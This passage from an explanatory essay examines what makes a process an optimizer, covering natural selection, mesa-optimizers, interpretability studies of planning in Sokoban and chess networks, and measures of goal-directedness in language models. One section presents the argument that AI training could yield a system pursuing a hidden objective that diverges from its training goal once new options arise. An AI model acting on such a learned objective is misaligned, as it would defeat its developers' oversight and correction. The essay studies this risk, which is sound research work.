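Selection approaches this limit only when it is weak. Suppose one organism in a population of 100 carries a good variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. If only the carrier reproduces, the variant is certain to take over, a gain of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. C is also 6.6 bits, so the general limit would allow a gain of 664 bits. The rest of the selection makes the takeover happen in one generation, which would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance but doesn't change the final result. A slight advantage leaves the timing mostly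 to chance, so a larger share of its effect is on the final result.

Small effects at many sites can add up to a large one. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites, where each good variant raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits per site, meaning the good variant was present about two-thirds of the time instead of half. Across all the sites, that still makes about 670 good variants, whereas chance alone would rarely produce more than 550. The whole genome held 88 bits, and C was only 0.0012 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues also calculate that a population could in theory acquire 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in about a million generations, but they consider it unlikely that this ever happened.

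It is also hard to tell from a finished genome how much information selection put there. A common method counts the sites where a mutation would be harmful and allows two bits for each, since DNA has four letters. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, test this method on a model in which the effect of every site depends on every other. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million sites and accepts beneficial mutations until no single change would help, which typically takes only about 17 mutations. Any change would then be harmful, so the method counts every site and gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all of the sequence is still random. In this model, about one random genome in 15 million is better than all of its neighbours, so reaching such a genome represents only about 24 bits.

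None of these measures provides the missing ranking. Hledík and colleagues' measure counts any difference that selection makes, so a population that keeps cycling through the same states can also score high.

### Twelve populations from one ancestor

Under the outcome-pattern account, evidence of optimization has to come from repeated runs. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Each lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples, which they can later revive so that the bacteria can compete with their ancestors.

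After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew on average about 70% faster than the original strain when the two competed for the same glucose. In all twelve populations, the cells had become larger and fitness had risen, quickly at first and then more slowly. Only six populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and only one began to feed on citrate, after about 31,000 generations. Citrate had been in the flasks from the start, but *E. coli* normally can't use it when oxygen is present. When Lenski's group revived frozen samples from that population and let them evolve again, some of the later samples produced citrate users, but the earliest ones did not.

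Whether the experiment shows a pattern therefore depends on the outcome one chooses. All twelve populations evolved faster growth on glucose despite different chance mutations, so selection in these flasks optimizes for it under the outcome-pattern account. Only one population evolved the ability to use citrate, and this depended on earlier mutations in that population.

The experiment tests persistence better than it tests plasticity. Chance mutations could have sent the populations in different directions, but their fitness changed in the same direction. All twelve populations started in nearly the same state, however, so the results don't show how broad the basin of attraction is. Fitness was still rising slowly after 50,000 generations, so the populations haven't settled into a target set either. They resemble Flint's example of a person trying to make money, who aims for a higher bank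 balance with no final amount.

### Do evolutionary trends have goals?

Many biologists would be reluctant to say that these populations have a goal. Okasha reports a common view that Darwinism rules out goal-directed evolution but allows that the products of evolution, organisms and their parts, behave in goal-directed ways. A salmon swimming upstream would be an example of such behavior.

McShea applies his field theory to evolution. He argues that most large-scale trends are goal-directed to some degree, and that the environment guides a lineage much as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium. One of his examples is the white-throated rail, a bird that flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago. The island probably had no predators, and the birds' descendants lost the ability to fly. Rising seas later covered the island and wiped them out. When the island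 emerged again, rails from Madagascar recolonized it and became flightless a second time.

McShea doesn't claim that any plan or mind guided the rails, so he accepts the main point of the common view. He disagrees with it about whether persistence and plasticity are enough for a goal. They are enough under the outcome-pattern account, but two runs from the same ancestral species are limited evidence of plasticity. McShea also points out that researchers have documented only a few of the proposed large-scale trends, such as an increase in body size.

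McShea's theory depends on causes as well as outcomes. If small birds can't become any smaller without dying, the average size of birds may rise as new species appear. He counts this trend as goal-directed because the lower limit is physical. An organism also can't have fewer than one type of cell. If the average number of cell types rises only because of this limit, he says the trend has no goal, since the limit is purely mathematical. The outcome-pattern account gives no reason to treat the two trends differently if they are equally regular.

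A trend can also be goal-directed in McShea's sense without improving anything. In the virus that causes COVID-19, mutations tend to replace other letters in the genome with U. The share of U rises until further replacements do enough harm for selection to stop them. McShea counts the tendency toward this balance as goal-directed, although mutation and selection push in opposite directions. Showing that evolution has goals in his sense therefore doesn't show that selection optimizes for fitness.

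### Looking for the represented objective

Natural selection should be easier to classify under the internal account. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search internally for options that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Yet they also describe evolution as a base optimizer, their term for a process that produces other optimizers. They say that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms according to their inclusive genetic fitness.

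They don't explain where this objective is represented. In a footnote, they say that the real situation is more complicated and that they don't expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny. They offer it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that one optimizer can produce another. Their text therefore doesn't show that evolution satisfies the definition, and the definition excludes evolution if taken literally.

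*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* concludes that natural selection has no stored objective. A programmer can point to the code that calculates a neural network's errors, but nothing in a forest calculates fitness. The post also makes a weaker argument, that no separate system does the optimizing. The search can only be attributed to something like "the environment" or "all matter on the surface of Earth".

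The same commenter who raised AlphaZero questions whether representing the objective matters. For example, one line of code replaces a guess y with y(1.5 − xy²/2), and repeating it brings y closer to 1/√x. If x is 4 and the first guess is 0.4, the next two guesses are 0.472 and about 0.498, approaching 0.5. The code minimizes the difference between x and 1/y² but never calculates it. Flint's square-root program would also work just as well without the line that computes its objective.

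The commenter suspects that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to stop people from inventing an objective to fit whatever a system does. To prevent this, it would be enough to require that someone can work out the objective fairly easily from the mechanism, without running the process. The line of code meets this requirement, and evolution meets it in part. We can predict from heredity and differences in reproduction that variants that leave more copies will become more common. But we have to study the climate to know whether this favours thick or thin fur, and for the lizards we have to know which colours are common.

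The post's author replied that the AlphaZero example had greatly reduced their confidence, and concluded that the requirement for an explicit representation needs changing. They still saw a difference between AlphaZero and evolution, because someone can edit AlphaZero's stored definition of checkmate to give it a new objective. Evolution stores no such definition. Someone would have to change the environment to redirect it, for example by replacing the glucose in Lenski's flasks with another sugar.

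### Selection, control and prediction

Cases like this have led people to divide optimizers into kinds. Natural selection seems to be a clear example of what Demski calls selection, because it tries many organisms and keeps the descendants of those that do well. But a population as a whole has only one history, so in this respect it is more like Demski's missile, which flies only once. The population can't return to the gene pool of a thousand years ago and try something else, unless a biologist has kept frozen samples.

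John Wentworth distinguishes searching in the world from searching in a model of it. To find the key that opens a lock, you could try every key in the lock, or you could measure the lock and compare it with drawings of the keys. Natural selection searches in the world, like someone trying each key, and each failed trial is a real organism. Stockfish tries moves on a model of the board, so it can evaluate a move that loses its queen without playing it.

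*Optimisation*, a forum post, instead distinguishes two reasons why something may be good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it worked. A hacker uses predictions to break into a computer, while bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic through selection, without making predictions. The post also counts a system as predictive if somebody designed it by making predictions.

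| Process | Does it try many options? | Where? | Do predictions guide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria evolving resistance | Yes | In the world | No |
| People breeding dogs | Yes | In the world | Partly, through the breeders |
| Stockfish choosing a move | Yes | In a model | Yes |
| Heat-seeking missile | No | Nowhere | Yes, through its designers |

The three distinctions therefore don't coincide, and they can overlap within one system. For example, a commenter on *Optimisation* suggests that prediction may be a kind of selection, in which a mind considers several hypotheses and keeps those that fit best.

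Gradient descent is harder to classify. The post calls it selective, but another commenter objects that it has no population and rejects no candidates. It adjusts a single network in the direction that reduces the error. Someone replies that each adjustment can be thought of as a choice among possible small steps. Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a design locally, with little or no foresight. But selection can only favour variants that a population has already produced, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction from the objective. This difference matters when using evolution to predict how training will turn out.

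### What selection leaves in organisms

A process can select for an outcome without producing anything that pursues it. Hubinger and colleagues note that most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that evolution selected in advance and aren't trying to achieve anything. Humans do plan, but rarely to spread their genes.

Contraception is the standard example. Sexual desire led to children often enough for selection to favour it. People who use contraceptives satisfy the desire without having children, and most of them are not making a mistake about how to maximize their fitness. *Optimisation* adds the example of eating so much ice cream that it causes heart problems. In both cases, people act on dispositions that used to promote reproduction but no longer do under current conditions.

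Biologists sometimes describe animals as if they were pursuing fitness. Okasha gives the example of female rats that kill their malformed offspring. A biologist might say that the mothers know these offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Selection could favour the behaviour for that reason, but the rat needs only a disposition to respond to certain signs. If an experimenter produced those signs in healthy offspring, a rat with that disposition would presumably kill them too.

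So even if selection is an optimizer for fitness, its products may optimize for something else or for nothing.

### The analogy with AI training

Arguments about AI often cite evolution because of this gap between process and product. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured genes for their effect on reproduction, but produced a species that likes sweet food and invented contraception. They argue that training an AI system to behave well could similarly produce a system that wants something else and acts on it once it has new options.

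The philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution was not, in any meaningful sense, trying to produce creatures that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. His objection depends on evolution having no stored objective. Nobody was checking whether early humans cared about their genes, and nobody could have changed the selection pressures if they didn't. Developers can test a system in situations they expect it to meet and retrain it if they find it has learned the wrong thing.

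Defenders of the analogy can reply that an objective used in training doesn't automatically end up in the network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, a network's outputs depend on what is inside it and no longer on the objective that selected it. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and either would explain its success in training. The programmer's objective was explicit throughout, so making an objective explicit doesn't remove the problem. Testing the agent with blue doors would show which it had learned, but someone would have to think of that test.

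*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* favours avoiding the comparison. It says Soares weakened an earlier argument, that an AI system's abilities could suddenly extend much further than its good behaviour, by basing it partly on evolution. It adds that he could have avoided the long debate about evolution that followed by arguing about AI directly. The commenter who defended the analogy replied that any two things differ in countless ways, and that a difference matters only if it undermines the point of the comparison. For example, the commenter said, lizards that evolve in circles have no bearing on whether humans care about their genetic fitness.

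That is a fair test, and the differences MacAskill describes are relevant by it. Humans show that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, whether or not evolution has a stored objective. But developers can inspect and correct what they are training, which matters to the claim that AI training will probably do the same. Evolution provides no evidence about how well such correction works, because no one attempted it.

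## A game-playing network and the search for a stored objective

Training a neural network is a search that may produce another search, much as natural selection produced human planners. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer. It is usually gradient descent, and it searches through possible settings of the network's weights (the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs). If the trained network runs a search of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below". Training scores the network on the base objective, but a mesa-optimizer scores its own options on a mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote.

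By their definition, this search must compare options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, using an explicitly represented objective.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce such a network. Suppose the network will face N situations, each needing a different policy. The base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend. It can spend them all on tuning the network for each situation in advance, or spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs. Each situation then gets

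(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x bits.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and search adds half a bit to the 5,000 that tuning alone would supply. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, and each situation gets 125 bits instead of 100. With 200, it is best to put all of P into search. The model assumes that building search takes the same amount of optimization however varied the situations are, which is doubtful, but it does explain why games with enormous numbers of positions are a good place to look for mesa-optimizers.

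### Two players with the same moves

Two programs play noughts and crosses. The first, a planner, tries every legal move, follows each one to the end of the game against the best replies, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result. The second looks up the position in a table that lists the planner's move for every position, and plays that move.

The two programs play identical games. They hit equally small targets and recover equally well from an opponent's unexpected moves, so they rate the same on both the target account and the outcome-pattern account. On the internal account, only the planner is an optimizer. Whoever filled in the table did the searching earlier, as the designer of the bottle cap did.

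The difference between the planner and the table matters when the game changes. If three in a row now loses, a programmer can edit the planner's rule for scoring finished games, and its search will find good moves under the new rule. The table would need new entries throughout. On a larger board, the planner still works, though slowly, while the table has no entries for the new positions. Hubinger and colleagues worry about how trained networks will act in unfamiliar situations, so they define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, regardless of its behaviour. For much the same reason, Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a system's mechanism.

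No table could do this for chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. A chess network with a hundred million weights has to compute its moves in positions it wasn't trained on. But it might do so by combining many rules of thumb, without evaluating any future moves.

### What counts as explicit?

The planner's objective is a line of code, while a trained network has only its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. Information about a goal may be spread over many of these weights and activations.

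*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained to find cheese in the top-right corner of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. The paper reports that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". Some of its circuits tracked the goal, and the researchers could steer the network by changing its activations, without retraining it.

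This goal is "explicitly represented" if that means someone can find it and edit it to change what the system does, but not if it means the goal is stored in one place. The first reading seems better, since a planner would still be an optimizer if its scoring rule were copied to ten computers. But as with the thermostat's dial, being able to edit a goal doesn't show that the system searches.

Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that this would make it hard to evaluate a given network. They also left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

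### Finding a plan in a Sokoban network

Much of the best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck and the puzzle becomes unsolvable. Playing well therefore requires some way of taking later moves into account.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban from rewards. The network is "model-free", meaning that nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a planning procedure. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them over to the next move, so the network can store a plan in them.

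The researchers looked for one using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle. The probes predicted these events far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations.

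A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues then changed the plan to see whether play changed. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern of activations that the probe associated with "never" on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. They ran 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, and repeated the test with patterns from untrained probes.

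| Route changed | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | From untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | From untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely across untrained probes, so they are a rough baseline. Still, a gap between 4% and 81% is hard to explain unless the network uses these activations to decide where to push the box.

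The plan also improves with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over the 15 extra runs through the layers. The network became able to use such pauses to solve more levels at about the same point in training as the probes became accurate.

This is good evidence that a plan guides the network's play. The evidence that the network *evaluates* plans is weaker. It consists of examples in which the probes first show an obvious but blocked route and then a longer one that works. Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, and they did not isolate an objective.

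### How the network chooses a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for each square, taken across the whole board. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, high values marked squares that a box or the agent would later leave in a particular direction.

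When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous move, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%. In another test, changing the channels for boxes made the agent switch to a different intended move 86.3% of the time.

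The network builds a path in these channels as follows:

- It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
- It extends these marks forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, going straight on more readily than turning.
- Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
- Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

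In the last step, the network compares options. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this with a level that had two equally good paths. Normally one path soon suppressed the other, but when the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both stayed active.

It is less clear what criterion the network uses to compare paths. In training, each move reduced the reward by 0.1 points, so the base objective favoured short solutions, but the path channels contain no measure of length. The network usually chooses a short path because its two ends meet sooner, so it starts suppressing the alternatives earlier. Similarly, when water is poured into a maze, the first water to come out has usually taken a short route, though nothing measured the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

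They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that its path channels act as a learned value function, a stored estimate of how good each move is. This is reasonable if any activations that rank moves can count as an objective. But the same activations also hold the plan, so the network has no separate objective that someone could replace without changing the search, as one can with the planner for noughts and crosses. The network has another output that estimates future reward, probably by counting active squares in the path channels. That estimate helps with training, but the network doesn't use it to choose moves.

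So this network has a plan and compares options, but it only partly meets the requirement for an explicit objective. It represents the targets and which moves lead towards them, while its preference for short paths exists only in the timing of the process.

### A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

Researchers had already found signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. The engine as a whole clearly satisfies the internal account, because the search program tries out lines of play and the network scores the positions they reach. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and tested whether the network looks ahead by itself.

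The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. A probe could use the network's activations to predict the destination square of this third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

The researchers also tested whether the network used this information. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. When they did this in a late-middle layer for the square where the third move would end, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Copying the activations for the most influential of the unrelated squares would lower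 it from 50% to about 37%.

This is evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues noted that they had not tested whether it compares several lines, which is what they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's computation into simpler pieces and also found that it reasons along several paths in parallel. Considering several lines is closer to search, but it doesn't require an objective that ranks them.

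The network does contain something like an objective. Besides suggesting moves, it has a value output that predicts who will win from a given position. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that the suggested moves and the value output can disagree. They worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different one. The network showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found in these puzzles too.

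Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Yet its value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose 97.0% of the time. Late layers seem biased toward safe play, since adjusting activations to counter this bias recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

The network could still be an optimizer despite these errors, since human planners also reject good sacrifices they first favored. But a stored objective has to guide a system's choices. The value output ranks positions, and the search program uses that ranking to compare the positions that possible moves would produce. The network doesn't do this when it runs without the search program. Someone who found the value output and assumed that it controlled the network's moves would be wrong about these puzzles.

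### From broad success to a model of the world

Examining a network in this way takes a lot of work, and the results may not apply to other networks. Some theorists therefore ask whether success at enough different tasks guarantees anything about what is inside a network.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

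The theorem says that anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its choices can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a lever opens a gate 30% of the time and we don't know this figure. We tell the agent that it can succeed either by pressing a blue button and then seeing the gate open at most k times in 100 pulls, or by pressing a red button and then seeing it open more than k times. A perfect agent presses whichever button offers the better chance. It presses red when k is 29 or less and blue when k is 30 or more, so by varying k we learn that the probability is about 0.3. An imperfect agent switches less precisely. With a δ of 0.1, the theorem limits the error to about 0.07 for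 goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001.

The method fails for agents that are good only at goals concerning the next state. Such an agent has to know which lever is more likely to work, but it would make the same choice whether the chances were 30% and 20% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover useful estimates of these chances from its choices.

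The theorem doesn't show that the agent has a stored objective, because the goal is supplied from outside each time. An agent that served any goal it was given equally well, and had no goal otherwise, would still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues contrast three kinds of inference. Planning derives actions from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a model, and their own method infers the model from behaviour and a goal.

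The theorem also doesn't distinguish a planner from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history, because it uses only the agent's choices. Someone could calculate a model of the world from such a table, much as they could calculate facts about the Moon's orbit from a table of tides. The table would contain a model in that sense, but it wouldn't have to use the model to select an action.

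Three papers from 2026 examine how far the result extends. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves versions of it for agents that act partly at random and for agents that see only part of their environment. It also notes that the goals in the original proof only require an agent to tell which of two events is more likely, not to move around the world intelligently. This is true of the buttons above, where only the first choice takes skill.

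*World Models in Pieces* (2026) challenges the assumption that an agent can be nearly optimal at every goal. For any chosen success rate, one can construct a composite goal on which a non-optimal agent falls below that rate. The problem is limited, because Richens and colleagues need good performance only on a small set of goals. The paper therefore aims for local guarantees, in which success at a particular set of goals certifies the agent's model of one particular transition.

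*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes good average performance instead of success at every goal. It shows that an agent in a partly hidden environment must still predict what will happen. Simple bets don't in general reveal the information the agent uses to predict, but bets with varying thresholds, like the varying k in the example, can. All three papers are about predictive models, and none derives an objective.

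### From behaviour to an agent's parts

Altair asked the broader question in 2024, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. He took it from John Wentworth and quotes Scott Garrabrant's version: "does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?" He calls an architecture agent-like if it has a model of the world that improves with observation, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values used to choose among those results. His definition is close to Hubinger and colleagues', but it makes the world model a separate requirement.

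He proposes taking a large class of policies (rules for turning observations into actions), running each one in many environments, and discarding those that perform badly. One would then try to prove that the remaining policies have the three parts. Tables are an immediate problem, since for any policy that performs well there could be a table that does the same thing.

Altair suggests excluding lookup tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations. If there are two possible observations at each step, a table for 30 steps needs more than a billion rows, and each further step doubles the number. A planner's description doesn't grow in this way. Another option is to test policies in more environments, because eventually a situation will come up that a finite table has no row for.

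A short program doesn't necessarily search, however. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if training favours short programs, it may produce a mesa-optimizer even from a single complicated maze, because a general method for finding paths can be shorter than a list of every turn. But Altair points out that "stay against the left wall" solves every maze without loops. That rule is very short, yet following it doesn't involve comparing routes. He concludes that the environments must be varied enough that such rules fail, but nobody has specified how varied that is.

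He hopes for a theorem that gives the least agent structure a policy could have, given its length, how long it has run and how well it has performed. He doesn't yet call this a conjecture, because "agent structure" and several other terms are still undefined. It may also be false, and he would be equally excited by a proof that some policy performs robustly without any agent structure.

Even a successful theorem might not identify the objective. Altair notes that a policy scoring well on one measure may be pursuing a different but similar one. The Sokoban network scores well on a reward that penalizes every move, although its path channels don't represent that penalty.

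## Language models and goals inferred from behaviour

A Go program plays to win from any position. A language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can plan a wedding given one prompt and argue against marriage given another. On the outcome-pattern account, the Go program has a clear target set, while the language model seems to have none because its results depend heavily on the prompt. Yet once given a task, the same model may pursue it through many steps and recover from mistakes.

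### The model, its prompt and its tools

Part of the puzzle comes from comparing different kinds of system. A model on its own is a fixed set of weights that turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text. A model prompted to win a game of Go is a better match for the Go program, because both have a task. A model with tools, such as ones for editing files and running tests, can also change things outside the conversation, see the results and adjust its actions.

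In Flint's terms, the model with tools is highly retargetable. Changing a few words in the prompt directs it towards a different outcome, just as changing a few memory cells in his robot changes where it takes the vase. Someone could also redirect a Go program by reversing the sign of its score, so that it plays to lose. People change a language model's prompt all the time, but users of a Go program never make that change, so we say that the program always tries to win.

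In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can avoid such choices. They describe agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and claim that any measurement of it depends on a reference frame. The frame sets the boundary between the system and its surroundings, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. We can likewise treat a prompt as part of the system, which gives many systems, each with its own goal, or as part of the surroundings, which gives one system whose goal, if it has one, is to follow its prompt.

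*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. One possible reply is that speed also depends on a reference frame but isn't a matter of opinion. However, physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames mathematically and leave open how to choose one.

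### Scoring a mouse at a fork

Somebody must make these choices before using the score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that they serve a given objective than by supposing that they are random. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, so it is a formal measure related to Yudkowsky's predictive approach to chess programs.

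Imagine a mouse at a fork with cheese on the left. If we suppose that it chooses at random, we give each direction a probability of one half. If we suppose that it wants the cheese, we expect it to go left more often, but we don't know how competent it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole family of predictions, one for each average level of success that the mouse could achieve. Each prediction is as random as possible given that level of success. At this fork, the family consists of every prediction of the form "left with probability p". The score uses whichever member predicts the mouse best:

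score = max E[Σ (log₂ p(choice) − log₂(1/n))].

Here E is the average over what the system actually does, the sum covers all of its decisions, and n is the number of options at each one. If the mouse goes left 90% of the time, the best prediction is 90%, and the score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Predicting 99% would give only 0.32, because it assigns too little probability to the mouse's wrong turns. A mouse that goes left half the time scores 0, and one that always goes left scores 1 bit. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues get 0.19 using natural logarithms, which is about 0.28 bits.

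If the cheese is always on the left at a fork, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that just turns left behave the same way. In the paper's version, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so a mouse that always turns left finds it half the time and scores 0. A mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53.

A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, since its results are just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative when a system does worse than chance. Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, which avoids the problem of scale that affected Wentworth's proposal. But the score grows with the number of decisions, so a mouse that makes ten perfect choices at separate forks scores 10 bits. The score therefore measures how much evidence of a goal the behaviour provides,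 and two systems' scores are comparable only if the systems face the same task.

### When nobody knows the objective

If we don't know what a system might be pursuing, we can try many objectives and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues do this either for a chosen class of objectives or for every objective that depends only on certain target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three objectives to try: getting it, avoiding it, and being indifferent to it.

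MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the target variables when measuring goal-directedness in systems that take instructions. Suppose a prompt tells a language model to go left or right, with equal probability, and the model always obeys. If the only target variable is where the model ends up, it scores 0 because it goes each way half the time. If the variables also include the instruction, the goal "end up where the prompt says" predicts every move, and the score is 1 bit. A language model that pursues different goals under different prompts can therefore be strongly goal-directed.

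But if the targets include the system's own actions, the problem of trivial targets returns, and any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. We could instead measure its goal-directedness towards some effect of the text, such as whether a program it writes passes its tests. However, the score may be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable the system is really pursuing.

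The highest-scoring objective may also differ from the one that shaped the behaviour. In one experiment, researchers calculated the best policy for crossing a windy grid to a goal region at the edge of a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the score for the true objective fell because more policies did well on it. The maximum score over many objectives stayed high because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if they were the only goal.

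The score also doesn't settle the problem of nearer goals raised by the liver example. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through certain intermediate effects, the highest score for those effects is at least as high as the one for the distant outcome. A system that appears directed at something next week must therefore appear at least as directed at the state of the world tomorrow. An observer can look for this sign without waiting a week, but a high score for a nearer effect doesn't show that the system would still pursue it if it no longer led to the distant outcome.

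### Having an ability and using it

A mouse may miss the cheese because it doesn't care or because it can't smell. In April 2025, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) ÷ (E[R\*] − E[R₀]).

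R is the system's result on a task, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R\* is the best result the system could get with its abilities. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The formula resembles the simple measure in *Optimisation Measures*, which divides the gain in average utility by a fixed unit, but here the system's abilities determine the unit.

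The two scores can differ greatly, as these imaginary mice show. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the predictive score assumes that the observer records only which side the cheese is on.

| Mouse | Finds the cheese | Could find it | Predictive score | Use of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good nose, always tries | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| Good nose, careless | 90% | 100% | 0.53 bits | 0.8 |
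| Poor nose, always tries | 60% | 60% | 0.03 bits | 1 |
| Good nose, wanders at random | 50% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Good nose, avoids cheese | 10% | 100% | 0.53 bits | −0.8 |

Everitt and colleagues tested language models on simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In some tasks the model had to measure the blocks itself. Each reading had a random error, typically 10% of the block's height, but the model could take any number of readings.

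| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
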